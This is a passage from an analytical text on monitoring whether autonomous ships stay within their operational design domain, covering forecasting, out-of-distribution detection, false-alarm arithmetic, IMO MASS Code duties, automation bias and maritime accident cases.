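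Forecasting further ahead gives a supervisor more notice, but it also produces more warnings about conditions that never arise. Ríos Insua and colleagues state that the forecast should cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer, and their example uses ten half-second steps. Those five seconds may be enough for an attentive driver, but someone in a remote operations centre could need many minutes. In the wave example, a forecast one hour ahead puts the probability of exceeding 2 metres at about 23% even without a trend. The sea that produced a standard warning at twelve minutes therefore produces a critical one at an hour, only because the forecast is less certain.

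The formula also tests only one future moment. A ship that will leave its ODD in five minutes and return in ten could pass a test for the twelve-minute mark. The designers can avoid this by checking every step up to k, and the method already calculates those intermediate forecasts.

Some exits from the operating limits can be predicted with hardly any statistics. The end of a sheltered leg is a fixed place on the chart, so the system can calculate the arrival time from the ship's position and speed. It cannot predict an encounter with fishing boats hidden by an island, because nothing in the data suggests that they are there. Ríos Insua and colleagues include a separate alert for observations that the forecast made very unlikely. A jump in the vessel count from zero to seven would trigger this alert, which would tell the supervisor that something unexpected had happened but give no advance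 warning.

A good forecasting model is hard to write by hand when the system contains opaque components. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes instead learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD).

### Restricting the domain after a fault

A ship can also leave its ODD without any change in the sea or the traffic. If one of its two radars fails, conditions that were acceptable a minute earlier may now be too demanding. The simplest response is to treat every such failure as an exit, as the example ship's ODD does. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* proposes a more flexible response for cars, in which the software reduces the ODD to a "restricted operational domain" that matches what the vehicle can still do. Colwell implemented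 this on the University of Waterloo's automated research vehicle.

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) summarises the design that Colwell and others published. Health monitors watch the vehicle's components and report to a manager program, which works out the restrictions that apply to the vehicle's operating domain. Another program checks whether the vehicle is within this restricted domain and passes the result to a module that selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

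On the example ship, losing one radar might lower the traffic limit from five vessels to two and raise the minimum visibility from two nautical miles to five. On the ordinary afternoon, visibility is eight nautical miles, still above the minimum, but three vessels are in range, so the ship is outside its restricted domain as soon as the radar fails. If only one vessel had been in range, the automation could have continued and the supervisor would not have needed to take over.

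This avoids some unnecessary handovers, but someone has to work out how much each fault reduces the ship's capability. Nolte and colleagues distinguish monitors that report only whether a component works from those that estimate how its condition affects the whole vehicle. For example, a camera with salt dried on its lens still has power and delivers images, so it passes a simple test, but it may detect small boats at only half the usual distance. Nolte's group captures such effects with graphs that show how the vehicle's skills depend on each other, with a measure of quality for each skill.

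Koopman and colleagues propose that a vehicle should occasionally test what it can still do by carrying out manoeuvres. A ship in open water could turn a few degrees each way and compare its response with the expected one. This would reveal weak steering before the ship reached a narrow channel, where discovering it would be dangerous.

Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, tested a related idea on a simulated automated ship. They divided the ship's surroundings into a few situations, defined by how many vessels of two types were nearby and whether the time to collision was short or long. Their software estimates the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. It then calculates the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations. If this probability exceeds a limit,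 the software blocks the most dangerous situation and recalculates. It can block up to four situations. In the simulation, blocking a situation meant the ship made a crash stop.

They ran 20 variants in which a disturbance, such as another vessel going faster than expected, took the ship outside its ODD. A fixed controller violated the requirements in all 20, while the adaptive version avoided violations in 14. But the requirements were very lax. The probability of a near collision within 50 situations had to stay below 95%, and the probability of having too little time to react below 99%. A ship with a 90% chance of a near collision would meet the first requirement. The experiment therefore shows that the method can bring a calculated risk below a chosen limit, but it is weak evidence that the ship would be safe. The method also depends on the ship detecting and classifying other vessels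 correctly, and Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not be equipped to detect that it is outside its ODD.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Rule checks work on quantities such as wind speed and wave height. But a camera image consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can write down the range of pixel values for which a neural network will recognise boats correctly. Developers therefore use out-of-distribution detection, a set of methods for detecting inputs that differ from the model's training data.

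Whether an input resembles the training data is a different question from whether the ship is inside its ODD. The ODD is a set of conditions that people chose and wrote down, while the training data are whatever pictures the developers managed to collect. The real world contains much that is in neither. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the differences with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The detector may also fail on a sign that is in the training data, because of how the developers set up the training.

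On a clear, calm morning, the example ship might meet a floating sauna under tow. The waves, visibility and traffic are well within their limits, so the ship is inside its ODD. But the training images contain no floating saunas, and the camera model may mistake this one for a hut on the shore. A rule check would not detect the problem, so an out-of-distribution detector would have to raise the alarm.

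The opposite happens with the seven fishing boats. The camera model recognises every one of them because its training images include thousands of similar boats, but the ship is outside its ODD because the traffic exceeds what the automation can handle. An out-of-distribution detector would not detect this, but the vessel count shows that the ship has left its ODD.

Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution as a region inside the ODD, because safety authorities recommend that developers specify the ODD first and then collect data to represent it. They note that the two sets don't have to be related in theory, and some of their own data fell outside the ODD. To train a runway detector for aircraft, they started with a public set of 12,212 synthetic images, found that only 64% were inside the ODD they had defined, and removed the rest before training.

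A system can measure how unfamiliar an image is in several ways. Torens and colleagues compare its brightness, saturation, disorder and number of edges with the same properties in the training images. Another method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar inputs well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. A third method converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier images.

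Simple image properties, such as brightness and saturation, work best for detecting a covariate shift, where the inputs change but their correct labels don't. For example, a picture of a boat is darker at dusk, but the correct label is still "boat". These properties are much less suited to detecting a semantic shift, where the content itself is new. A picture of a floating sauna in good light, for instance, probably has ordinary brightness and saturation.

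Christensen and colleagues study hazards that a ship can't recognise from the position, speed and size of objects alone. A flag that warns of a diver covers only a few pixels, and a collision-avoidance system that considers only positions and speeds won't keep away from the person underwater. It would also treat a burning vessel as an ordinary obstacle, although the vessel needs a wider berth. The researchers' system uses a fast monitor that compares embeddings, followed by a slower vision-language model that can interpret an image and describe it in words. They tested vision-language models on 40 harbour scenes and found that those answering in under ten seconds retained most of the understanding of slower ones. They describe the sample behind their evidence for the fast monitor as small, so it is still unclear how often the monitor would miss a real hazard or react to a harmless one.

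### A comparison on runway images

Dario and colleagues ran one of the clearest comparisons of monitors, using their runway detector, a type of system that an aircraft could use to work out its position while landing. They trained the detector on images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or drew its outline too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images.

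They then added three monitors. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a landing approach. The out-of-distribution monitor checked the brightness, saturation, disorder and edges of each image. The third monitor rejected results when the detector's internal values differed from those of correct detections in training. Dario and colleagues call this "out-of-model-scope" monitoring because it checks for signs that the model is failing. Other researchers often classify such methods as out-of-distribution detection, but Dario and colleagues separate them because an unusual internal value may come from either an unfamiliar image or the model's mistake on a familiar one.

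The first three columns of figures below are percentages of all images. The last, calculated from them, is the share of rejected images on which the detector had made an error.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were real errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
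| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, and combining them helped because they often caught different ones. But they also rejected images that the detector had handled correctly, and these made up 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that this is still too many for safety-critical use.

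The detector made errors on 20.2% of the images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time. The last column shows that the ODD monitor and the out-of-distribution monitor did barely better, at 22% and 21%. The out-of-model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance.

This comparison slightly understates the usefulness of the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the boundary of the approved conditions. If the aircraft is too far to one side, the monitor should raise an alert even when the detector finds the runway. Dario and colleagues also deliberately chose simple techniques for the out-of-distribution monitor, so others may give better results. The finding still matters for ships because it means that neither leaving the ODD nor having an unusual image is necessarily a reliable sign that a learned component is about to fail.

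A second experiment added artificial brightness, blur, fog and noise to the test images, at three levels of severity. In the heaviest fog, the detector made errors on 29.3% of the images. The out-of-distribution monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of images, but it also rejected 66.6% of all images unnecessarily. In effect, it detected the fog and rejected almost every image. That could be sensible if heavy fog is rare and outside the ODD, but on a coast where fog is common, it would make the automation useless for much of the year.

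The out-of-distribution monitor did badly on images blurred as if seen through frosted glass. At medium severity, the detector made errors on 38.6% of the images and the monitor caught only 6.0%. A salty or icy camera window might produce a similar effect at sea, so a good result in fog doesn't show that the monitor will work in other kinds of poor visibility.

### Tests with simulated ships

Few tests of out-of-distribution detection on ships have been published. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, monitored a vessel's movement instead of its camera footage. Their system has two neural networks. One uses the last 60 seconds of data, such as speed, rate of turn and rudder angle, to predict the next 60 seconds. The other is an autoencoder trained on normal operation, and it flags predicted movements that it can't reconstruct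 well.

They tested it in simulation on five vessels, including two large cargo ships, and introduced disturbances for two minutes at a time. The results depended on the vessel and the disturbance. When they added random errors to the position measurements of a 160-metre cargo ship, the system wrongly flagged 8% to 17% of normal data at the setting that caught 95% of abnormal data. For a 175-metre container ship with abnormally large rudder movements, the figure was 11% to 25%. It was below 0.3% when they increased the ocean current, but they could test this only on three small craft, because the simulator's models of the cargo ships didn't include currents.

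A stronger current is easy to recognise because it changes several of a vessel's movements at once. Small position errors are harder to detect, especially when the ship is changing course at a waypoint. Isaku and colleagues suggest that the rudder movements of an ordinary turn can then look like a fault.

The percentages are shares of individual data points, which the system collects once a second. If the monitor flagged 8% to 17% of normal data on a real voyage, it would show false flags for about five to ten minutes of every normal hour. Designers could have the system alert a supervisor only after a flag has lasted for some time, but this would also delay real alarms, and it would help little with a false one that lasts for a whole turn.

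The rates may also differ in service. To calculate them, Isaku and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the system caught 95% of the abnormal test data. On a real ship, the designers have to choose the threshold before they know what abnormal data will look like. The paper's default threshold is three standard deviations above the average reconstruction error in training. Isaku and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce missed detections while accepting more false alarms, though such a high threshold would normally lead to more missed detections and fewer false alarms.

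The system's 60-second forecast could not predict disturbances before they started, because they began at random times. The system could only detect their first effects and extrapolate. An extra 60 seconds would help a supervisor who needs several minutes, but it would not be enough.

### How detection fails

The monitor usually depends on the same sensors as the automation it is checking. If the example ship's radar gradually loses sensitivity, it detects fewer small boats. The vessel count falls, so the traffic appears to be further inside its limit just as the ship becomes less able to avoid a collision. An error in the satellite position could also cause the software to place the ship on a sheltered leg after it has left. An independent sensor makes such errors easier to find, because the two measurements will differ. Dario and colleagues point out that this independence is difficult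 to achieve in computer vision, where there may be no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

The sensors cannot detect some other conditions. The ODD for the runway detector required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the images came with no weather data. The ODD monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle, so adding fog to an image would not have changed its result. Similarly, a ship's instruments cannot detect a fog bank beyond their range or boats behind an island.

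A cautious monitor would therefore have three possible results for each limit: inside, outside and unknown. If the ship treats "unknown" as "outside", it will alert the supervisor whenever an important measurement is missing. This is safer than treating "unknown" as "inside", but applying it to every hidden stretch of water on a Norwegian coast may make the alarms almost constant. Designers can reduce the number of alarms by excluding the worst stretches during route planning, as the B ZERO project does with conditions that are hard to measure.

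Neural networks can also assign high confidence to wrong results. Many monitors reject a result only if the model's own confidence score falls below a threshold. If the camera model classifies a low grey barge as part of the shoreline with 98% confidence, such a monitor accepts the result, and the barge is left out of the vessel count. The rule check then uses the wrong count, even though the check itself is working correctly.

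Missed objects are especially hard for a monitor to catch, because it may have nothing to examine. In the runway experiment, the out-of-model-scope monitor checked the internal values behind each runway that the detector reported. With the strongest artificial noise, the detector made errors on 81.6% of the images. The monitor caught the errors on 4.7% of all images and missed those on the other 76.9%. Dario and colleagues attribute this weakness to the monitor's close ties to the detector, which the noise also disturbs. Another likely reason is that the detector often reported no runway, which would have left the monitor with no values to check.

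The limits themselves can also be wrong. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, argue that autonomous systems need methods to detect whether they have left their operating envelope or whether their model of that envelope is inaccurate. Suppose the example ship enters a strong tidal current where the waves are only 1.5 metres high, but short and steep. The ship meets every condition in its ODD, yet struggles to keep its course. A monitor that also compares the ship's actual track with the planned one would detect the problem, but couldn't distinguish a steering fault from an ODD that wrongly omits wave steepness. The cause matters afterwards because the owner can repair the steering, but an error in the ODD affects every ship that uses it.

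### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if exits from the operational design domain (ODD) are rare. Suppose that one watch-hour in 1,000 contains an exit, and that the monitor catches 99% of exits and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. In 100,000 watch-hours, it would catch 99 of the 100 exits and raise 999 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms would be false.

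| | Alarm | No alarm | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real exit | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No exit | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

P(exit | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of hours with a real exit, d is the share of exits that the monitor catches, and f is the share of other hours with a false alarm.

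Even if the monitor caught all 100 exits, the share of real alarms would still be about 9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the monitor raised one false alarm in 1,000 hours instead of one in 100, about half of its alarms would be real. For 90% of them to be real, it could raise only about one false alarm in 9,000 hours.

The same monitor would appear much more reliable on a harder route. If one hour in 20 contained a real exit, about 84% of its alarms would be genuine. A crew that has learned to trust the monitor in a busy strait may therefore get mostly false alarms from it on a quiet coast.

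With the original figures, a supervisor with three ships sailing around the clock would get a false alarm about every 33 hours, and one of the ships would actually leave its operating limits about every two weeks. That is not a heavy workload, but the supervisor will learn that most alarms are false and may respond more slowly.

The monitors in these experiments are far from the 1% in the example. The runway monitors rejected between 6.6% and 31.1% of images unnecessarily, and Isaku and colleagues' system flagged 8% to 17% of the normal data from the cargo ship with position errors. These rates are per image or per second, so they can't be converted directly into false alarms per hour. To keep false alarms to 1% of hours, a monitor that made an independent judgement every second could be wrong only about once in 360,000 judgements. In practice, errors tend to come in groups, which makes the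 requirement less strict, but only long trials on real ships can show by how much.

A 99% detection rate is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of exits, a developer would need it to catch about 300 real exits in a row. At one exit per 1,000 watch-hours, this would take one ship about 34 years of continuous sailing. A fleet could collect the data sooner if the software stayed the same and someone recorded any exits the monitor missed. Until then, developers have to test monitors mainly on simulated or staged exits, which leaves out the ones they haven't thought of.

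## Whether the system or the supervisor should raise the alarm

A monitor that misses some exits from the operational design domain (ODD) can still be useful if a person is watching too. But if the designers expect the supervisor to catch what it misses, and the supervisor expects an alarm whenever something is wrong, nobody is watching for the exits it misses. Someone therefore has to decide before the voyage whose job it is to notice an exit.

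The owner can make the system responsible for noticing when the ship goes beyond the automation's operating limits and calling the supervisor, who is then free to do other work. If the supervisor is responsible instead, they have to watch continuously and step in without an alarm. The owner can also make both responsible, so that the problem goes unnoticed only if both miss it.

Whether the supervisor did anything wrong on the evening with the fishing boats depends on who was responsible for raising the alarm. If the system had to call the supervisor, the supervisor could properly spend 15 minutes berthing another ship. If the supervisor had to watch for trouble, those 15 minutes were a lapse, though the owner made it almost inevitable by assigning three ships to one person.

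### How cars and ships divide the duty

For cars, SAE's J3016 divides the duty by level of automation.

| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who has to notice that the car is leaving its ODD | Who makes the car safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Automation | Automation | Driver, after a request to intervene |
| 4 | Automation | Automation | Automation |

At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but it might not detect its own limits, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the software has to detect that the car is about to leave its ODD and issue a request to intervene, an alarm for the driver to take control.

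A Level 3 driver doesn't have to monitor the road, but does have to be "receptive". J3016 compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored it. The driver has to be receptive to requests to intervene and to obvious faults in the vehicle, such as a broken suspension part, which a person can feel even if the software sends no alarm. This second duty transfers badly to ships supervised from a remote operations centre (ROC), because the supervisor can't feel the hull start to shudder, as someone aboard might.

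Rødseth and colleagues make a similar distinction for ships. Under partial automation, the operator has to judge when to intervene. Under constrained autonomy, the system calculates a response deadline, the shortest time for which it can keep the ship safe without human help, and calls the supervisor early enough for them to respond in time. This lets the supervisor leave the controls between calls.

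An owner who describes a ship as constrained autonomous is therefore claiming that its monitor reliably detects when the ship leaves its operating limits. If the monitor often misses this, the ship is in practice under partial automation, and the supervisor doesn't know it.

The car levels are also a poor guide to how people supervise a ship. The Nippon Foundation rates Genbu as equivalent to Level 4, at which no human has to notice anything, yet people watch the ship from shore. Unlike a driver, who has only one car to think about, a supervisor with three ships may have to watch one closely while waiting for alarms from the other two.

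### What the MASS Code requires

Under paragraph 8.3.2.2 of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (the MASS Code), an autonomous or remotely operated system should be "able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD" (operational design domain). Other provisions cover the alarm and the people who receive it.

| Provision | Requirement | Who acts |
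| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.3.2.2 | Detect whether the current state meets the ODD | System |
| 8.4.5 | Notify crew and remote operators when the ship enters a fallback state, and while it stays there | Ship's systems |
| 8.7.1 | Understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene if required | Crew and remote operators |
| 13.4.1 | Consider an alert when a critical system leaves its ODD or is about to | Alert system |
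| 16.5 | Provide a simple, independent way to override automated navigation immediately | Designer, for whoever has control |
| 18.2.4 | Enable remote operators to know when conditions deviate from the ship's operational envelope (OE) | Designer, for remote operators |

Chapter 13 goes further than paragraph 8.3.2.2 because it mentions a warning that a system is "about to exceed" its ODD, which a monitor can give only by forecasting. The warning appears in a list of examples for "specific consideration" and applies only to systems critical to the ship's operation, so an applicant could probably argue for a monitor that reports exits only after they happen.

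For navigation, the MASS Code comes closer to requiring a forecast. The navigation system should continuously analyse the situation, predict how it will develop, and alert the master if the ship needs to depart from the voyage plan. But a ship can stay on its planned route while the traffic around it exceeds the automation's limits, so this alert doesn't cover every case in which the ship leaves those limits.

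An alert should give the person who receives it enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert. The system should also keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. If a screen serves several ships, it should sort the alerts by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. If the owner had employed a second operator at the next desk, that person could have received the example ship's alarm on the evening with the fishing boats.

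IMO is less clear about how much the people have to notice for themselves. They should be able to "supervise" the system, which could mean watching it continuously or being available when it raises an alarm. Verifying its decisions sounds like continuous work, but the words "as appropriate" leave open how much is required. Watchkeeping duties should also "maintain operational attentiveness", which suggests that IMO expects them to do more than wait for an alarm.

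These duties fit together if the system's alarm is the main safeguard and the person is a backup, but much less well if the monitor is wrong. Remote operators should know when the ship leaves its OE, but they would normally learn this from data that the ship sends. If the radar misses a group of boats, they are missing from both the monitor's count and the operator's screen. The override in paragraph 16.5 doesn't help, because someone has to notice a reason to use it first.

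The MASS Code lets owners settle this question in the description of each mode of operation, which should identify how each function is supervised and by which "agent", a term that includes software as well as people. An owner could enter only "remote operator", but it would be far more useful to specify whether the operator watches continuously or only answers alarms, because the two jobs need different numbers of people.

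### Bainbridge's impossible task

The best-known argument against relying on a human monitor is in Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants where automation ran the process and an operator had to take over when something went wrong. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". She gives two separate arguments for this, which apply to ships to different degrees, though the phrase is easy to mistake for a remark about boredom.

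One argument for having the system raise the alarm is that even highly motivated people stop watching a display effectively after about 30 minutes if almost nothing changes on it. Looking out for rare abnormalities is therefore "humanly impossible", so an automatic audible alarm has to do it. This leaves open who would notice if the alarm failed. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

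The phrase "impossible task" comes from an argument about checking decisions. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the person's opinion should prevail when the two disagree.

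The argument about decisions applies only partly to ships. Owners often automate navigation to save labour, not because they think officers can't do it, and an experienced officer may well recognise a bad manoeuvre. It is also easier to check whether a ship is inside its ODD than to check its choice of course. If the limit is five boats, for example, a supervisor who can see seven knows the ship is outside it. The argument is stronger when software compares dozens of possible tracks through dense traffic and the supervisor sees only the one it selected.

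The argument about attention applies almost fully, because a supervised ship is meant to spend most of its time with nothing going wrong. Bainbridge based it on vigilance studies that Norman Mackworth published in 1950. In the most famous one, people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half-hour, but still caught most of them. "Impossible" is therefore too strong if it means that a bored supervisor notices nothing, but fair if the ship's safety depends on the supervisor noticing nearly everything. An exit once in 1,000 hours is also far rarer than Mackworth's double steps.

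Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the example ship's steering gear is slowly failing. The autopilot applies more and more rudder to stay on course, so the track on the supervisor's screen stays straight until the rudder reaches its limit. Bainbridge argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and proposed that they also monitor for unusual movements, which here means an alarm on the rudder angle.

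Under the MASS Code, systems should handle failures and continue at reduced performance. This is close to the graceful degradation that Bainbridge advised against in computers. The Code can be reconciled with her advice if the ship announces each loss as it happens. The Code's examples of conditions for an alert include loss of redundancy, such as the failure of one of two radars.

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch credits Bainbridge with predicting problems with automation that later led to accidents. Better displays have not removed the main difficulty, which is that a supervisor has little reason to keep looking at a display that almost never shows a problem.

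### Automation bias

A supervisor might miss an exit through boredom, but also because people with a generally reliable automatic aid tend to take its silence as evidence that all is well. Psychologists call this automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) with students who monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had an aid that announced most of the events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it about 40% of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events about 3% of the time. The instruments showed these events correctly to both groups.

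The participants were students in a laboratory rather than ship's officers, and they had little at stake. But the result suggests that using a monitor makes the supervisor less likely to notice the monitor's mistakes, which weakens the case for relying on the supervisor to correct them. An owner therefore can't assume that an officer who has done well on a conventional bridge will do as well when an alarm does most of the monitoring.

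A person can also make the opposite error and follow an automatic recommendation that other instruments contradict. For example, a supervisor who sees a green "inside ODD" message may discount a camera image showing many kayaks.

### What accident investigators have found

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) has reached a view close to Bainbridge's from its work on conventional ships. In MAIB's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Andrew Moll, then the chief inspector, wrote that "humans do not make good monitors" and that under-stimulated people will find other things to do. He saw a need to radically rethink the human watchkeeper's role. Riviera (2025) describes the same pattern in MAIB's investigations, where a lone officer loses interest and tires from constantly monitoring a ship instead of navigating it.

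Moll added that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to danger. The evidence came from a study of ECDIS, the electronic chart system on a ship's bridge, conducted jointly with Danish investigators. This weakens the case for relying on alarms to make up for poor human attention, because the same people may turn the alarms off.

On 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran aground near Trondheim at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin, as gCaptain's *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* reports. The second officer, alone on watch, admitted falling asleep. None of the 16 people aboard was hurt.

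Ships carry a bridge navigational watch alarm system to detect when the officer on watch has stopped responding. The officer has to show signs of activity at set intervals, for example by pressing a button. Otherwise, the system sounds an alarm on the bridge and then alerts someone elsewhere on the ship. According to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025), the Norwegian Maritime Authority's inspection confirmed that the system was off before the grounding. The officer had maintained that no alarm sounded.

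The ship therefore lost both safeguards at once, the human watchkeeper and the independent alarm meant to wake someone if the watchkeeper failed. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have made a grounding like this seem very unlikely, but that calculation would have assumed the alarm was on.

David McFarlane, a marine safety consultant, has suggested that the alarm should switch on automatically when a ship leaves port. IMarEST (2025) reports his estimate that an international rule requiring this would take four to ten years to come into force. Designers of automated ships could do something similar at once by allowing automated navigation only while the ODD monitor is running. If someone disables the monitor, the automation should hand over control or not start.

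Adding people to the bridge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In 2022, the ferry company Condor's ship Commodore Goodwill collided with the fishing boat L'Ecume II, killing three fishers. According to Davies (2026), in *Tired Condor crew's attention was five times more likely to lapse*, the Bahamas Maritime Authority found that shift patterns had left the crew short of sleep and that a "normalised" culture of not integrating lookouts had contributed to the collision. A lookout who isn't part of the bridge team may notice something without this changing what the ship does. An ROC could have the same weakness if one person watches the cameras and another has the authority to intervene.

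When the container ship Solong hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate in March 2025, neither ship had a dedicated lookout, according to MAIB's preliminary findings reported by The Independent. Visibility in the area was patchy, so radar and alarms mattered more than usual.

These cases show how watchkeeping fails but not how often, because MAIB investigates collisions and doesn't receive reports of the thousands of nights when an officer looked up and changed course. The cases also come from crewed ships. A supervisor ashore may sleep more regularly and have colleagues in the room, but also has less to do and can't see the sea directly.

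On 19 September 2025, the uncrewed 4.58-metre survey vessel X18 and the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend collided at a wind farm off Felixstowe, and X18 sank. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) lists the vessels' ability to see and communicate with each other among the subjects of the investigation. MAIB had not published the causes by September 2026, so the accident can't yet support either side of the argument.

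### What the system cannot report

A monitor can compare the wind speed with a limit every second for a year, which is a large advantage over a person, who would get bored. But it can't report a danger that its designers left out of the ODD, such as the kayaks, and a supervisor who trusts it has no reason to look for such dangers.

Faults in shared equipment have the same effect. If salt on a camera window hides small boats from the automation, it probably hides them from the monitor too, so the alarm is least likely to sound when the supervisor most needs it. A record of the monitor's performance would also omit these failures unless a person or another sensor noticed them.

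False alarms cause a different kind of failure. Automated ships rarely leave their operating limits, so most alarms can be false even with a very good monitor. After ten alarms about boats that turn out to be waves, a supervisor may reasonably finish another job before checking the eleventh, and will respond late if that one is real.

Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor then misses more exits. They can also combine alerts, as IMO advises, because a fog bank that affects two cameras and a visibility sensor doesn't need three alarms. Combining alerts gives the ROC fewer alarms without hiding any information, but it doesn't help when a single alarm is false.

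Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to increase the rate of computer failures artificially, because the operator would stop trusting the system. The same objection could apply to staging exits from the operating limits to keep supervisors alert. Announced drills in a simulator avoid this problem, but they lack the surprise that makes real exits hard to notice.

A monitor can also fail to escalate an alarm that nobody answers. Under the MASS Code, if nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a secondary alarm should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship. For other alerts, the Code refers designers to IMO's existing standard for bridge alarms. An unanswered request to intervene should be escalated at least as strictly as an unanswered fire alarm, since a secondary alarm could wake the two people aboard the example ship.

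### When both have the duty

Neither the system nor the supervisor is reliable enough alone, so the obvious answer is to use both to detect when the ship leaves its operating limits. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same cases.

Suppose the system misses 5% of exits, and the supervisor, working without alarms, would miss 40%. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(supervisor misses, given that the system has missed)

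If the system's and the supervisor's errors are independent, the supervisor misses 40% of the exits that the system misses, the same share as for any other exits. Both then miss 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2% of exits. But if the supervisor sees only what the system shows, an exit that is invisible to the system may be invisible to the supervisor too. In that case the 0.40 rises to 1, and both miss 5%.

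| Share of the system's misses that the supervisor also misses | Missed by both | Missed per 1,000 exits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% (independent errors) | 2% | 20 |
| 70% (partly shared information) | 3.5% | 35 |
| 100% (same information) | 5% | 50 |

In the last row, the supervisor and the monitor together detect problems no better than the monitor alone, although the owner also pays for the supervisor.

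Testing the system and the supervisor separately wouldn't reveal this. If their errors are independent, the supervisor misses 20 of the 50 exits that the system missed and 380 of the 950 that it caught. If they fully share information, the supervisor misses all 50 of the first group and 350 of the second. The supervisor's overall miss rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, in both cases. To find out which row applies, the owner has to test the supervisor on exits that the system misses.

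At one exit per 1,000 watch-hours, three ships sailing around the clock would have about 26 exits a year. Both watchers would miss the same exit about once every two years if their errors were independent, and about once every nine months if they relied on shared information.

Automation bias makes the 40% uncertain, so the officers' miss rate is useful only if it is measured with the monitor running. If an owner tested officers without an alarm and found that they missed only 3% of exits, the calculation for independent errors would give 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15%. If the same officers missed 40% once they had an alarm to rely on, the true figure would be 2%, about 13 times higher.

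The calculation also assumes that the supervisor acts on every genuine alarm. Suppose that false alarms have taught the supervisor to dismiss one genuine alarm in ten. Of 1,000 exits, the system announces 950, and the supervisor ignores 95 of those. With the 20 to 50 exits that nobody notices, 115 to 145 get no response. In this example, distrust of the alarm causes more failures than missed detections do. An owner in this position would gain more from reducing false alarms than from training the supervisor to watch more closely.

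Designers can make a supervisor's errors less dependent on the system's by providing information from other sources, such as a shore radar, calls from other ships or a lookout aboard. A raw camera picture is better than a display that shows only the objects the software has recognised, although salt on the camera window still affects both. None of this helps if the supervisor is busy with another ship, because they won't notice a problem that the alarm has missed.

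The MASS Code calls for independence in dealing with other dangers. It says that mitigation measures should consist mainly of independent layers, and that the means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. It also says that the system controlling the ship's stability should allow continuous supervision by an independent function or a human who can detect failures. The navigation chapter requires independence only for the override, not for the ODD monitor. Approval should require it for the monitor too, because an independent override is of little use to a supervisor who gets all their information from the system that has failed.

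### What each can reasonably be asked to detect

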